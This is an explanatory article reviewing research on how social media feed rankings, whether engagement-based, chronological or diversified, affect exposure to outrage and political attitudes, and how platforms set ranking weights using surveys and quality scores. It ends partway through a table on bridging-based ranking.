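William Brady, who led the study of outrage and likes on Twitter, later avoided some of these difficulties by running an experiment with rankings his team had built. Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, lets outsiders create feeds for its users. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the researchers recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who were active on Bluesky. For eight weeks around the presidential election of November 2024, each had one of three feeds, chosen at random:

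- an engagement-based feed that imitated those of X and Meta;
- a chronological feed;
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post very often.

The team analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The engagement-based feed contained more political posts and more moral outrage than the chronological feed. The university puts the increase at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from Northwestern's business school, gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% probably refers to outrage. Nearly a quarter of all the posts analysed were political. If the chronological feed had the same share, a 57.3% increase would mean that almost two-fifths of the posts in the engagement-based feed were political.

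People shown the engagement-based feed also overestimated how much others in their network disliked the other party. They were less accurate about how acceptable others found toxic posts, but two accounts from Northwestern conflict on the direction of the error. The university quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", which would mean they overestimated others' tolerance. Kellogg Insight reports that they underestimated it. The second version is more likely, because both accounts call the result unexpected and Brady offers an explanation that fits it. He suggests that toxic posts often start fights, and a reader who sees the fights may conclude that people disapprove.

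The diversified feed showed people less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one, and gave them a more accurate idea of what others considered appropriate. After the election, people with the diversified feed also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed. This is evidence that a feed can be calmer without being less enjoyable, at least over eight weeks.

It is less clear why the diversified feed was calmer. Kellogg Insight says the feed only reduced the exposure of accounts that engagement-based ranking overexposes, without judging content. But Northwestern University says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. If Northwestern's account is right, some of the fall in toxicity was built into the design, and the experiment cannot show how much limiting extreme users would achieve on its own.

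The researchers wrote the rankings and assigned them at random, so they can be confident that the engagement-based feed caused people to see more outrage. They can be less sure that X's or Meta's ranking does the same, because they tested an imitation. Bluesky's users also lean left, and only 6% of its posts were toxic, so results could differ on other platforms.

### Mislabelled posts, volunteers and access

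A researcher who wants to know whether a feed amplifies toxic posts needs software to find them, and the software's mistakes distort the measurement. If 6% of posts in the chronological feed and 12% in the ranked feed are toxic, the true amplification is 100%. Software that finds 90% of toxic posts but also flags 5% of harmless ones will flag 10.1% of the chronological feed and 15.2% of the ranked one, so the researcher will report amplification of only about 50%. If the software makes different mistakes in the two feeds, for example because one contains more sarcasm, the researcher could instead overestimate amplification.

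Anger is especially difficult to label. Software may wrongly label a post as angry because it makes a joke or quotes an insult in order to condemn it. Human readers may also misjudge the emotions of writers from another background, as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* acknowledges. The study also used GPT-4 to judge tweets, but without access to their images.

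That study and the study of values on X both relied on browser extensions. People who agree to install an extension may differ from other users, and a desktop browser extension doesn't record what they see in a phone app.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that used software instead of human volunteers. The researchers created 1,120 accounts on X and had GPT-4o operate them as 14 invented people with different ages, backgrounds and political views. From 5 to 28 November 2024, each account had four sessions a day on the ranked feed and four on the chronological one. For each post, GPT-4o could like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

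The ranked feed amplified toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it reduced them for right-leaning accounts. The researchers found that existing software labelled political and polarising posts poorly, so they built their own classifier and checked it against 200 tweets they had labelled by hand.

This design gives researchers control over who the users are and how they behave, but it has its own baseline problem. The agents chose whom to follow from a page of accounts that X suggested, so X's recommendations influenced the chronological feed too. As Morosini and colleagues note, the ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so their ratio measures the whole difference between the feeds, not just the order of posts. A model instructed to react to at least one post in five also may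 not behave much like a person who mostly scrolls.

Companies can make this research easy or impossible. The agents had to imitate human browsing so X would not suspend them. Twitter's experiment was possible only because employees had the data, and several departments had to approve the paper before publication. Huszár and colleagues say the reviewers asked for no changes and that, to their knowledge, Twitter had never refused permission for a paper. That is reassuring about this study, but it doesn't help outsiders repeat it, because Twitter offered other researchers only aggregated data, citing its users' privacy.

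### How one user's feed affects another's

Randomised experiments normally rely on the assumption that treating one person does not affect anyone else, which does not hold on social media. If people with the ranked feed see an angry post and share it, their followers with the chronological feed will see it too. The two feeds become more alike, and the measured difference shrinks. Huszár and colleagues therefore think they probably underestimated the effects of ranking.

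The groups also affect each other through the ranking model. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) describes how reactions from people in a test change the performance data for a post, which changes how often the platform shows it to people outside the test. If a new ranking leads people in the test to like more cat videos, the platform may also show more cat videos to everyone else.

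Tests that divide only the users also cannot show whether a new ranking encourages creators, because both groups see posts by the same creators, as *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) explains. One solution is to divide the creators as well, so that users in each group see only posts by creators in the same group. But this changes what each user can see. According to *The Price of Isolation* (2026), the resulting error for new posts with little engagement history can be as large as the effects companies typically try to measure. For the feed as a whole, the error was about ten times smaller.

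Another solution is to assign whole clusters of users to the same ranking. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) tested a ranking that took into account how a reader's feedback might encourage a post's creator to keep posting. An ordinary A/B test, which randomised individual readers, found only small gains, but a test that randomised clusters found that the number of creators who kept posting rose by 5.26%. However, there are far fewer clusters than users, so cluster tests are less precise and can easily miss small effects.

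### Why small tests miss what creators would do

Even a clustered test may not give creators much reason to change their style. For example, a politician might have 100,000 followers, 1% of whom are in a test of a chronological feed. A provocative post might get 30 reactions per 1,000 followers in the ranked feed and 20 in the chronological one, while a calm post gets 20 in the ranked feed and 22 in the chronological one. Because 99% of the followers still see the ranked feed, the provocative post would get 2,990 reactions in total and the calm post 2,002.

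| Feed that followers have | Reactions to a provocative post | Reactions to a calm post |
|---|---|---|
| 99% ranked, 1% chronological | 2,990 | 2,002 |
| All chronological | 2,000 | 2,200 |

During the test, the politician will keep provoking people. If the platform moved everyone to the chronological feed, calm posts would do better and the politician might switch to writing them, but the test cannot detect this effect.

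This can make the measured amplification badly wrong. If provocative posts make up 50% of the ranked feed and 40% of the chronological feed during the test, the ratio is 1.25. If their share of a chronological feed would fall to 20% once creators had adapted, the ratio between the two systems would be 2.5. (These numbers, like the politician's, are invented.)

The error could also go in the other direction. If everyone had a chronological feed, creators could gain reach by posting more often, and some would fill the feed with spam. Eckles made this point about Twitter's study of politicians, who had adapted their tweets to the ranked feed. He said he would not be surprised if some of the study's main results disappeared or reversed after accounting for how politicians would respond.

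The same limitation applies to the Bluesky experiment. The engagement-based feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared, but the experiment altered only what they read. Most of their followers used other feeds, so an angry post got no more attention than before.

A platform could learn more by changing the ranking for a whole country and waiting. Stray and colleagues note that users took three to six months to adapt in some experiments, and creators may keep adapting after that. When Facebook reduced the reach of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers switched to sensational crime stories, so a test that counted only health and political posts would have made the change look successful.

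## What feed experiments found about political attitudes

Seeing angrier posts for months may not change how someone votes. To test whether a feed changes people's political views, researchers have given randomly chosen users a different feed and then asked them about those views.

Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other 20 has a gap of 60. Affective polarisation differs from issue polarisation, which is how far apart the two sides are on policies such as immigration, so a feed could change one without changing the other.

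### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In the best-known experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to test a chronological feed during the 2020 American election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). From 24 September to 23 December, some of the tens of thousands of consenting users had the chronological feed, while the others kept the usual ranked one.

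The participants were heavy users. Compared with the average American user, those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the research team's press release in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*. The table shows how the chronological feed changed what people saw.

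| Content | Share of Facebook feeds | Change on Facebook | Share of Instagram feeds | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Some of these percentages are large, but they apply to small categories. In 100 Facebook posts, the changes amount to about two more political posts, two more from untrustworthy sources, and one or two fewer uncivil ones. The changes might also have offset each other, since less incivility could calm people while more political and misleading material could agitate them.

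The chronological feed did not significantly change issue polarisation, affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Two related experiments on Facebook also found no measurable change in polarisation. One removed reshared posts, which cut political news in people's feeds by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants knew less about the news as a result. The other experiment showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, and this had no measurable effect on belief in false claims.

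Guess and colleagues concluded that their findings "rule out even modest effects", as Reason (2023) reported. That is a fair conclusion about the effect of three months of a different feed on one person, but the experiments show little about the effect of social media over decades. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect of the ranking changes on affective polarisation at less than 0.03 standard deviations (SD). Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 1.1 SD over forty years. If social media had caused all of that growth at a steady pace, three months would account for about 0.007 SD, which these experiments could not have detected. The institute sees other reasons to doubt that social media contributed much.

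Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published. But Meta paid the research costs, and Andrew Lensen, who teaches artificial intelligence at Victoria University of Wellington, pointed out that the academics had to trust the company to supply the data faithfully. Lensen also criticised Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, for presenting the studies as showing little evidence that social media causes harmful polarisation. The academics who led the project were more careful, saying they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They said three months may have been too short, or people may have had too many other sources of information.

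### The emergency changes

During the experiment, Facebook introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, intended to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, even though the changes altered the ranked feed that the study compared with the chronological one.

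Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year they examined. They argue that readers of the original study could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

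The ranked feed in the experiment had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, which is the same gap as the 68.8% increase measured from the other side. Even if the temporary changes had caused the whole 24% fall and been active throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would still have had about 22% less without them. By this rough calculation, the changes could account for nearly half of the gap.

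The calculation is only a guide, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the decline covered only the second half of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that election misinformation may also have surged before the vote and then faded by itself. The public does not know exactly when Facebook made most of the changes or what each one did.

Guess and colleagues had already written in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results, which answers part of the criticism. Random assignment also still allows a fair comparison between the two feeds people actually had. But that comparison does not show what would have happened with Facebook's ordinary feed, and readers of the paper could not have known that the ranked feed had changed partway through.

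The dispute is mainly about exposure, and its implications for attitudes are less clear. The emergency changes probably made the difference in untrustworthy content larger than usual, yet attitudes still did not change, which slightly strengthens the finding that such content has little short-term effect. But if Facebook's ordinary feed was more inflammatory than the emergency version, switching away from it might have had a larger effect than the experiment found.

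### Switching X's ranking on and off

Guess and colleagues studied only people who left a ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied switches in both directions, without help from X. They recruited 4,965 active American users through the polling firm YouGov. Of these, 3,759 had been using X's ranked "For you" feed and 1,206 its chronological "Following" feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

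The table shows the results for all four groups. The figures for policy priorities are average scores, and the others are shares of participants.

| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Chronological to ranked | Ranked throughout | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Prioritised issues such as crime, inflation and immigration | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
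| Considered investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching on the ranking raised engagement and moved several opinions in a conservative direction. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of the group to about the 55th.

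Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect, even though three times as many people took part in that comparison. The estimated effect of switching it on depends on the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, so it is less certain than it would be if it were based on all of the nearly 5,000 participants.

Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change in opinions, while Democrats' views hardly changed. However, Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to compare these groups reliably.

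### The accounts people kept following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Someone who discovers a conservative activist in the ranked feed and follows the account will still see the activist's posts after returning to the chronological feed. Switching the ranking off therefore doesn't undo its earlier effects.

The study has some evidence for each step. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the ranked feed, while liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%. Posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and posts by news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. People who switched to the ranked feed also became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal accounts.

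At the end of the experiment, the researchers checked participants' chronological feeds, including those of people who had been using the ranked feed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. The difference must have come from whom people followed. It did not exist before the experiment.

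The opinions in the table fit this explanation too. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed held roughly the same views as those who had used it all along. For example, 40.9% of those who had switched and 41.0% of those who had always used it did not view Zelensky positively. This would make sense if the ranking changes views soon after people start using it and has little further effect. The similarity could also be a coincidence, because the people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and more often used X for serious news.

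The weakest part of this explanation is the claim that the newly followed accounts changed people's opinions. The study did not test whether those accounts or other posts in the ranked feed were responsible. It also had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may react more strongly to a ranked one. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics made little difference, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

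### Moving hostile posts up or down

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed the position of just one kind of post. They recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign, all Democrats or Republicans with at least some politics in their feeds. A browser extension rearranged each person's feed before it appeared.

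A language model checked every political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. These posts made up 10.6% of participants' feeds.

The experiment lasted ten days, with no changes to feeds for the first three. In one trial, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half of the participants. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that suited the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. The table compares people whose feeds were changed with those whose feeds were not, using results from the study's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

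| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed (0–100) | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Most participants (74.2%) said they had not noticed any effect of the extension, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects on anger and sadness did not last until the final survey, and the researchers did not check whether the change in warmth lasted after that survey.

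The estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for the effect of seeing fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be almost zero or about twice the estimate. Oddly, removing nearly all hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. Perhaps the posts researchers picked to suit people's politics were unusually persuasive, or perhaps the similarity is a coincidence.

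A much longer experiment found a smaller effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 Americans either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months from September 2024. The alternatives favoured constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or news from reliable sources. Taken together, they reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 points. They had no significant effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy between the parties.

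Piccardi and colleagues equate their 2.11-degree effect with three years of rising polarisation in the United States, and Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5-point effect with two and a half years. These conversions depend heavily on the measure. If affective polarisation grew by 1.1 SD over forty years, an effect of 0.027 SD equals only about one year's growth. Neither experiment showed that the effect keeps growing, so the conversions don't imply that a few more months of a better feed would undo a few more years of polarisation.

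The two results also measure different things. Piccardi's 2.11 is the change in warmth towards the other party alone. The longer study's 1.5 points combine an increase in warmth towards the other party with a decrease in warmth towards people's own.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Platform and year | Participants | Length of changed feed | Change | Feelings about the parties | Other political views |
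|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Tens of thousands | Three months | Ranked to chronological | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | 1,206 | Seven weeks | Chronological to ranked | No significant change | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | 3,759 | Seven weeks | Ranked to chronological | No significant change | No significant change |
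| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | 727 | Seven days | Fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | Not reported |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | 529 | Seven days | More hostile posts | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party | Not reported |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | 9,386 | Up to six months | Five alternative rankings | Gap 1.5 points smaller | No significant change in support for violence |

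The experiments' results are more consistent than the headlines about them suggested. Moving people from a ranked feed to a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 or on X in 2023. Neither study found an effect on affective polarisation. The effect of 0.027 SD in the six-month experiment is also below the Integrity Institute's limit of 0.03 SD for the Meta experiments, so a "null" result and a "significant" one can describe effects of about the same size.

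Gauthier and colleagues tested switching X's ranking on and off in the same weeks with the same questions, so differences between platforms and years cannot explain why the effects differed. The remaining explanations are the direction of the switch and the kind of people who had chosen each feed. If followed accounts are the reason, the Meta experiment would have missed effects that Facebook's ranking had already had by 2020. This is a reasonable suspicion, but nobody has tested switching the ranking on at Facebook, where people mostly befriend those they know and may pick up fewer political accounts from the feed.

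Followed accounts could also help explain why Piccardi and colleagues found an effect among people who already used a ranked feed. Their extension demoted hostile posts even from accounts the person followed, which switching to a chronological feed does not do. Gauthier and colleagues make a similar argument about experiments in which people stopped using Facebook. Deactivating it in 2018 reduced polarisation, perhaps because people also stopped seeing posts from the accounts they followed.

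The strength of the treatment probably matters as well. Piccardi's extension removed nearly ten hostile posts per 100, whereas the chronological feed on Facebook removed one or two uncivil ones. The categories differ, but the gap is large. X also had far more political content to rearrange, since about half of the posts that Gauthier's team recorded there were political, compared with 13.5% on Facebook.

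The effect of timing is harder to assess. In autumn 2020, Americans were hearing about the election from many sources, so changing one may have mattered less. But two of the experiments that did find effects also took place during an election campaign. Opinions about Ukraine or the Trump investigations may have been easier to change in 2023 because people had held them for less time than their party loyalty.

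Studies can also miss an effect because of what they measure. If everyone moves a little to the right, the distance between the two sides stays the same and neither side need dislike the other more, so a measure of polarisation would not detect the shift. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, which reports the Bluesky experiment, treats mistaken beliefs about what others consider acceptable as a more important effect of ranking than direct changes in attitudes.

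### Which claims about engagement ranking the experiments test

None of these experiments isolated the effect of ranking by engagement. On Facebook, switching to a chronological feed also removed the measures against low-quality content. The Meta experiment is therefore good evidence that switching one user to a chronological feed for three months does little to depolarise them, but weaker evidence that ranking for engagement is harmless.

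The study of X shows that the platform's ranked feed as a whole moved some people's opinions, but it does not show why the feed leaned conservative. Engagement is one plausible cause. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain (*Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026) that the most engaging political content on X happened to be conservative, so the change in attitudes could be a by-product of competition for attention. He added that the same kind of ranking might favour the other side elsewhere.

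But other causes are possible. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. Twitter's boost for paying subscribers, for example, would have favoured whichever side had more of them. Twitter's ranking already gave right-wing parties more additional reach in 2020, before Musk bought the company, so his preferences are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though this doesn't prove that engagement explains the rest.

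Piccardi and colleagues tested how hostile posts affect readers, not whether engagement ranking promotes them. In their data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement might therefore favour political posts without favouring hostile ones over moderate ones.

The evidence that ranking promotes hostility comes from studies of exposure. In Milli and colleagues' study, Twitter's ranked feed had about three more hostile tweets per 100 than the chronological one. In Piccardi's second trial, people whose feeds gained between two and three hostile posts per 100 felt colder towards the other party. Together, the two findings do not establish that Twitter's ranking makes people dislike each other, though they may suggest it.

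If the combined argument were right, people who switched to X's ranked feed for seven weeks should have become colder towards the other party, but Gauthier and colleagues found no sign of increased affective polarisation. The two studies may have counted different kinds of posts as hostile, or the extra entertainment in the ranked feed may have offset the hostility. The effect may also fade as people get used to the feed.

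Like other small tests, these experiments could not show how creators would respond. Stray and colleagues expect that changing everyone's feed would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, because less polarised users would share fewer polarising posts and creators would adapt. They could not test this prediction.

A better test of engagement itself would use new users who do not yet follow anyone. The platform could randomly assign them to feeds that weight replies and likes differently, keep the rest of the ranking the same, and compare whom they follow and what they believe a year later. This would separate the effect of engagement from the effects of the owner's preferences and of accounts people had followed earlier.

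## Changing what the ranking rewards

A platform that wants a different feed can change the weights on the reactions it already predicts, or add other signals, such as survey answers or a language model's assessment of the post. Much of the evidence on these options comes from company staff. Cunningham and colleagues include employees of LinkedIn and Pinterest, and they draw heavily on leaked Facebook documents and on what people from seven platforms told them. Those people have seen data that outsiders cannot get, but companies are more likely to talk about changes that worked.

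### Choosing the weights

Companies mostly set weights through A/B tests, surveys and judgement. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, worked out which weights would be best in a simple model. One user chooses between two creators, one of whom has made a more valuable item. The platform predicts several behaviours, such as clicks and saves, which differ in three ways:

- value-faithfulness, or how much more likely the user is to do it with the better item;
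- variance, or how far the predictions stray because the platform has limited data;
- strategy-robustness, or how much it costs a creator to provoke the behaviour without improving the item.

The best weight for the user is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by variance. Suppose, using invented numbers, saves have a faithfulness of 0.6 and clicks only 0.2, but people save so rarely that the variance is 0.6 for saves and 0.1 for clicks. Saves then get a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1 and clicks get 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2. With these weights, the better item ranks first 76% of the time. If the platform ignored variance and gave saves three times the weight of clicks, the better item would rank first 73% of the time. A platform may therefore have a good reason to rely on clicks even when it knows saves are better evidence of value.

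Strategy-robustness has no effect on the user in this model. Both creators put the same effort into tricks, so their efforts cancel out and the ranking doesn't change. Only the creators are worse off, because they spend effort on the tricks. This result depends on tricks having no effect except to move items up the ranking. In the contest model of Immorlica and colleagues, users dislike the tricks themselves, so a designer would need to make tricks harder to use for the users' sake as well as the creators'.

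Milli and colleagues tried their formula on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They treated the "love" reaction as the standard of value, measured how closely the other five reactions correlated with it, and then ranked popular links from 2017. The formula gave the most weight to "love" and "wow". Compared with Facebook's weights at the time, it selected links with more "value", less misinformation and better sources.

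The gain in value is partly circular, since the researchers defined value by one of the reactions they were weighting. The other gains are more convincing because they are based on ratings from fact-checkers and outside experts. But no user saw the new ranking, and publishers had no chance to adapt to it.

### Counting dislikes

When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions and X gave extra weight to replies to friends, both were changing positive weights. A platform can also subtract points for predicted dislikes, as X does. According to a 2022 Facebook analysis, people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Facebook nevertheless trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the close button in the corner of a post, and added the model's predictions to the ranking.

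Cunningham and colleagues report a 3.3% rise in measures of whether posts were "worth your time" and a 4.3% rise in measures of whether they led to useful political discussions. The prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. They give no figure for the loss in engagement.

Negative signals can be abused, mainly by a creator's opponents, who can report or block an account together to reduce its reach. Some platforms limit how much one person's feedback can count, or give each user a trust score based partly on past reports. Facebook found that dislikes from a diverse set of people helped identify low-quality accounts, and a single group of opponents would find that diversity hard to imitate.

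### Surveys that train a model

Platforms can also ask users directly about the items they are shown. YouTube surveys some viewers about videos they have watched and trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. The predicted answer becomes another term in the ranking score, with its own weight. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues organised were already using surveys about individual items.

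The company chooses at random whom to ask, so the answers don't come mainly from the small minority of users who press buttons most often. But it collects few answers compared with clicks, and predicting them is hard. One platform said its predictions typically correlated with the actual answers at about 0.2. By the reasoning in Milli's model, such a noisy signal should get a modest weight even if it is very faithful.

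Survey answers depend heavily on wording. People answer differently when a platform asks whether a post makes them angry than when it asks whether the post would make others angry. On five-point scales they mostly choose 4 or 5, which may be why one YouTube survey offered four positive options ("good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding") and only one negative option.

Ranking posts partly by predicted survey answers can reduce harmful content. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that surveys also helped to keep users, but in 2024 the researchers knew of no clear public evidence for this.

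Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which viewers rate how well a video matches their interests. The ranking gives videos with high predicted interest a modest boost and moves those with low predicted interest down. In tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and "total user engagement" rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no number.

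*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, gives a more detailed account and was also written entirely by Meta employees. They asked people how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Adding a person's answer to a model that predicted whether they would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers about interest or about whether the video was worth their time hardly improved the prediction.

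The ranking adds a fixed bonus if the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76. It subtracts a penalty if the chance is below 0.38, and the penalty grows as the chance falls. Between the two thresholds it does neither. The researchers set the lower threshold so that about 60% of the posts below it would get an unfavourable answer.

In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and likes by 0.17%, while reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%. The gains were small for the company and somewhat larger for users. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks of data cannot show whether the change benefits people in the longer run.

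Another problem is that the question asks people to predict their behaviour, not to judge whether they would be glad of it. A smoker who wants to quit can truthfully say that they will probably buy another packet. Asking whether a video was worth the viewer's time comes closer to measuring what the reflective self in Kleinberg's model wants, but the answers were of little use in predicting return visits, which the company needs.

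Creators cannot choose who gets a survey, though they can ask their fans to answer generously. It is easier to game the model that predicts survey answers. Both of Meta's models base their predictions partly on predicted engagement, so a video that provokes the right mixture of likes and watch time can score well whatever viewers would have said about it. The survey then serves mostly to find better weights for the existing engagement signals.

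### Quality scores and long-term retention

A quality score is the same for every viewer. It may come from paid raters, software trained on their judgements, or a simple rule. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. YouTube has software that recognises sensational, tabloid-style videos. Facebook has used raters' opinions on whether posts inform, connect or entertain, along with measures of how much traffic a website gets from elsewhere.

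These scores often conflict with predicted engagement. In a 2019 Facebook analysis, posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be low quality by the company's own measure. Giving weight to quality therefore usually lowers engagement at first. The best evidence on whether the drop lasts comes from holdout groups, whose members don't receive a change for months or years.

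When YouTube demoted videos that it classified as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of the holdout group. Facebook did the reverse and removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. In both cases, a team that decided after a few weeks would have chosen the ranking that was worse for the company in the longer run.

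These are the companies' own results, which Cunningham and colleagues took from two books and leaked documents. They fit the belief of many workshop participants that several kinds of quality score increase long-run retention. They don't show that every definition of quality increases retention, or that a score that keeps people on YouTube is good for them.

Creators can game a quality score by copying whatever features the raters or the software look for, but some features are harder to copy than others. In 2019, people in Kosovo and Macedonia ran a large share of Facebook's most popular pages for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans, mainly by reposting material that had already done well elsewhere. A score based on the text might rate such a post highly, since the original author may have written it well, but a score based on who posted it first would not. A website's traffic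 from outside Facebook is also hard to fake, because the site has to attract those readers elsewhere.

Nobody can measure the effect of a single post on retention, so companies mainly use retention to choose the weights on other signals rather than to rank posts directly. Each set of weights needs a large experiment that runs for months, and there are too many possible sets to test them all. Existing data would be faster to use, but people who write long comments may stay because they are keen users, not because commenting kept them.

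Workshop participants thought that reactions requiring effort, such as long comments, reposts with added text, bookmarks and follows, were usually the most valuable for retention. *Save, Revisit, Retain*, by Pinterest researchers, develops the use of bookmarks by linking each save to the user's later visits to the saved item, so that the ranking can favour saves that people come back to. This seems sensible. Rewarding the whole list is more worrying, because Facebook gave some of the same reactions its highest points in 2018, and people also write long comments when they are furious.

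An individual creator can do little to inflate retention, but the company can, for instance by sending more notifications. People may also keep returning out of habit or because their friends are there. Surveys about the whole platform could in principle detect this, but their results rarely change enough to guide decisions. Broad outcomes such as well-being typically change by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) over one to six months, and Facebook's major change in 2018 raised the share of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%.

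### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours content approved by people who usually disagree. Suppose that 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning readers see three posts. (The numbers are invented.)

| Post | Left-leaning readers who approve | Right-leaning readers who approve | Total | Lower of the two | Balance (lower ÷ higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a right-wing politician | 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 0.05 |
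| Report on flood relief | 45 | 35 | 80 | 35 | 0.78 |
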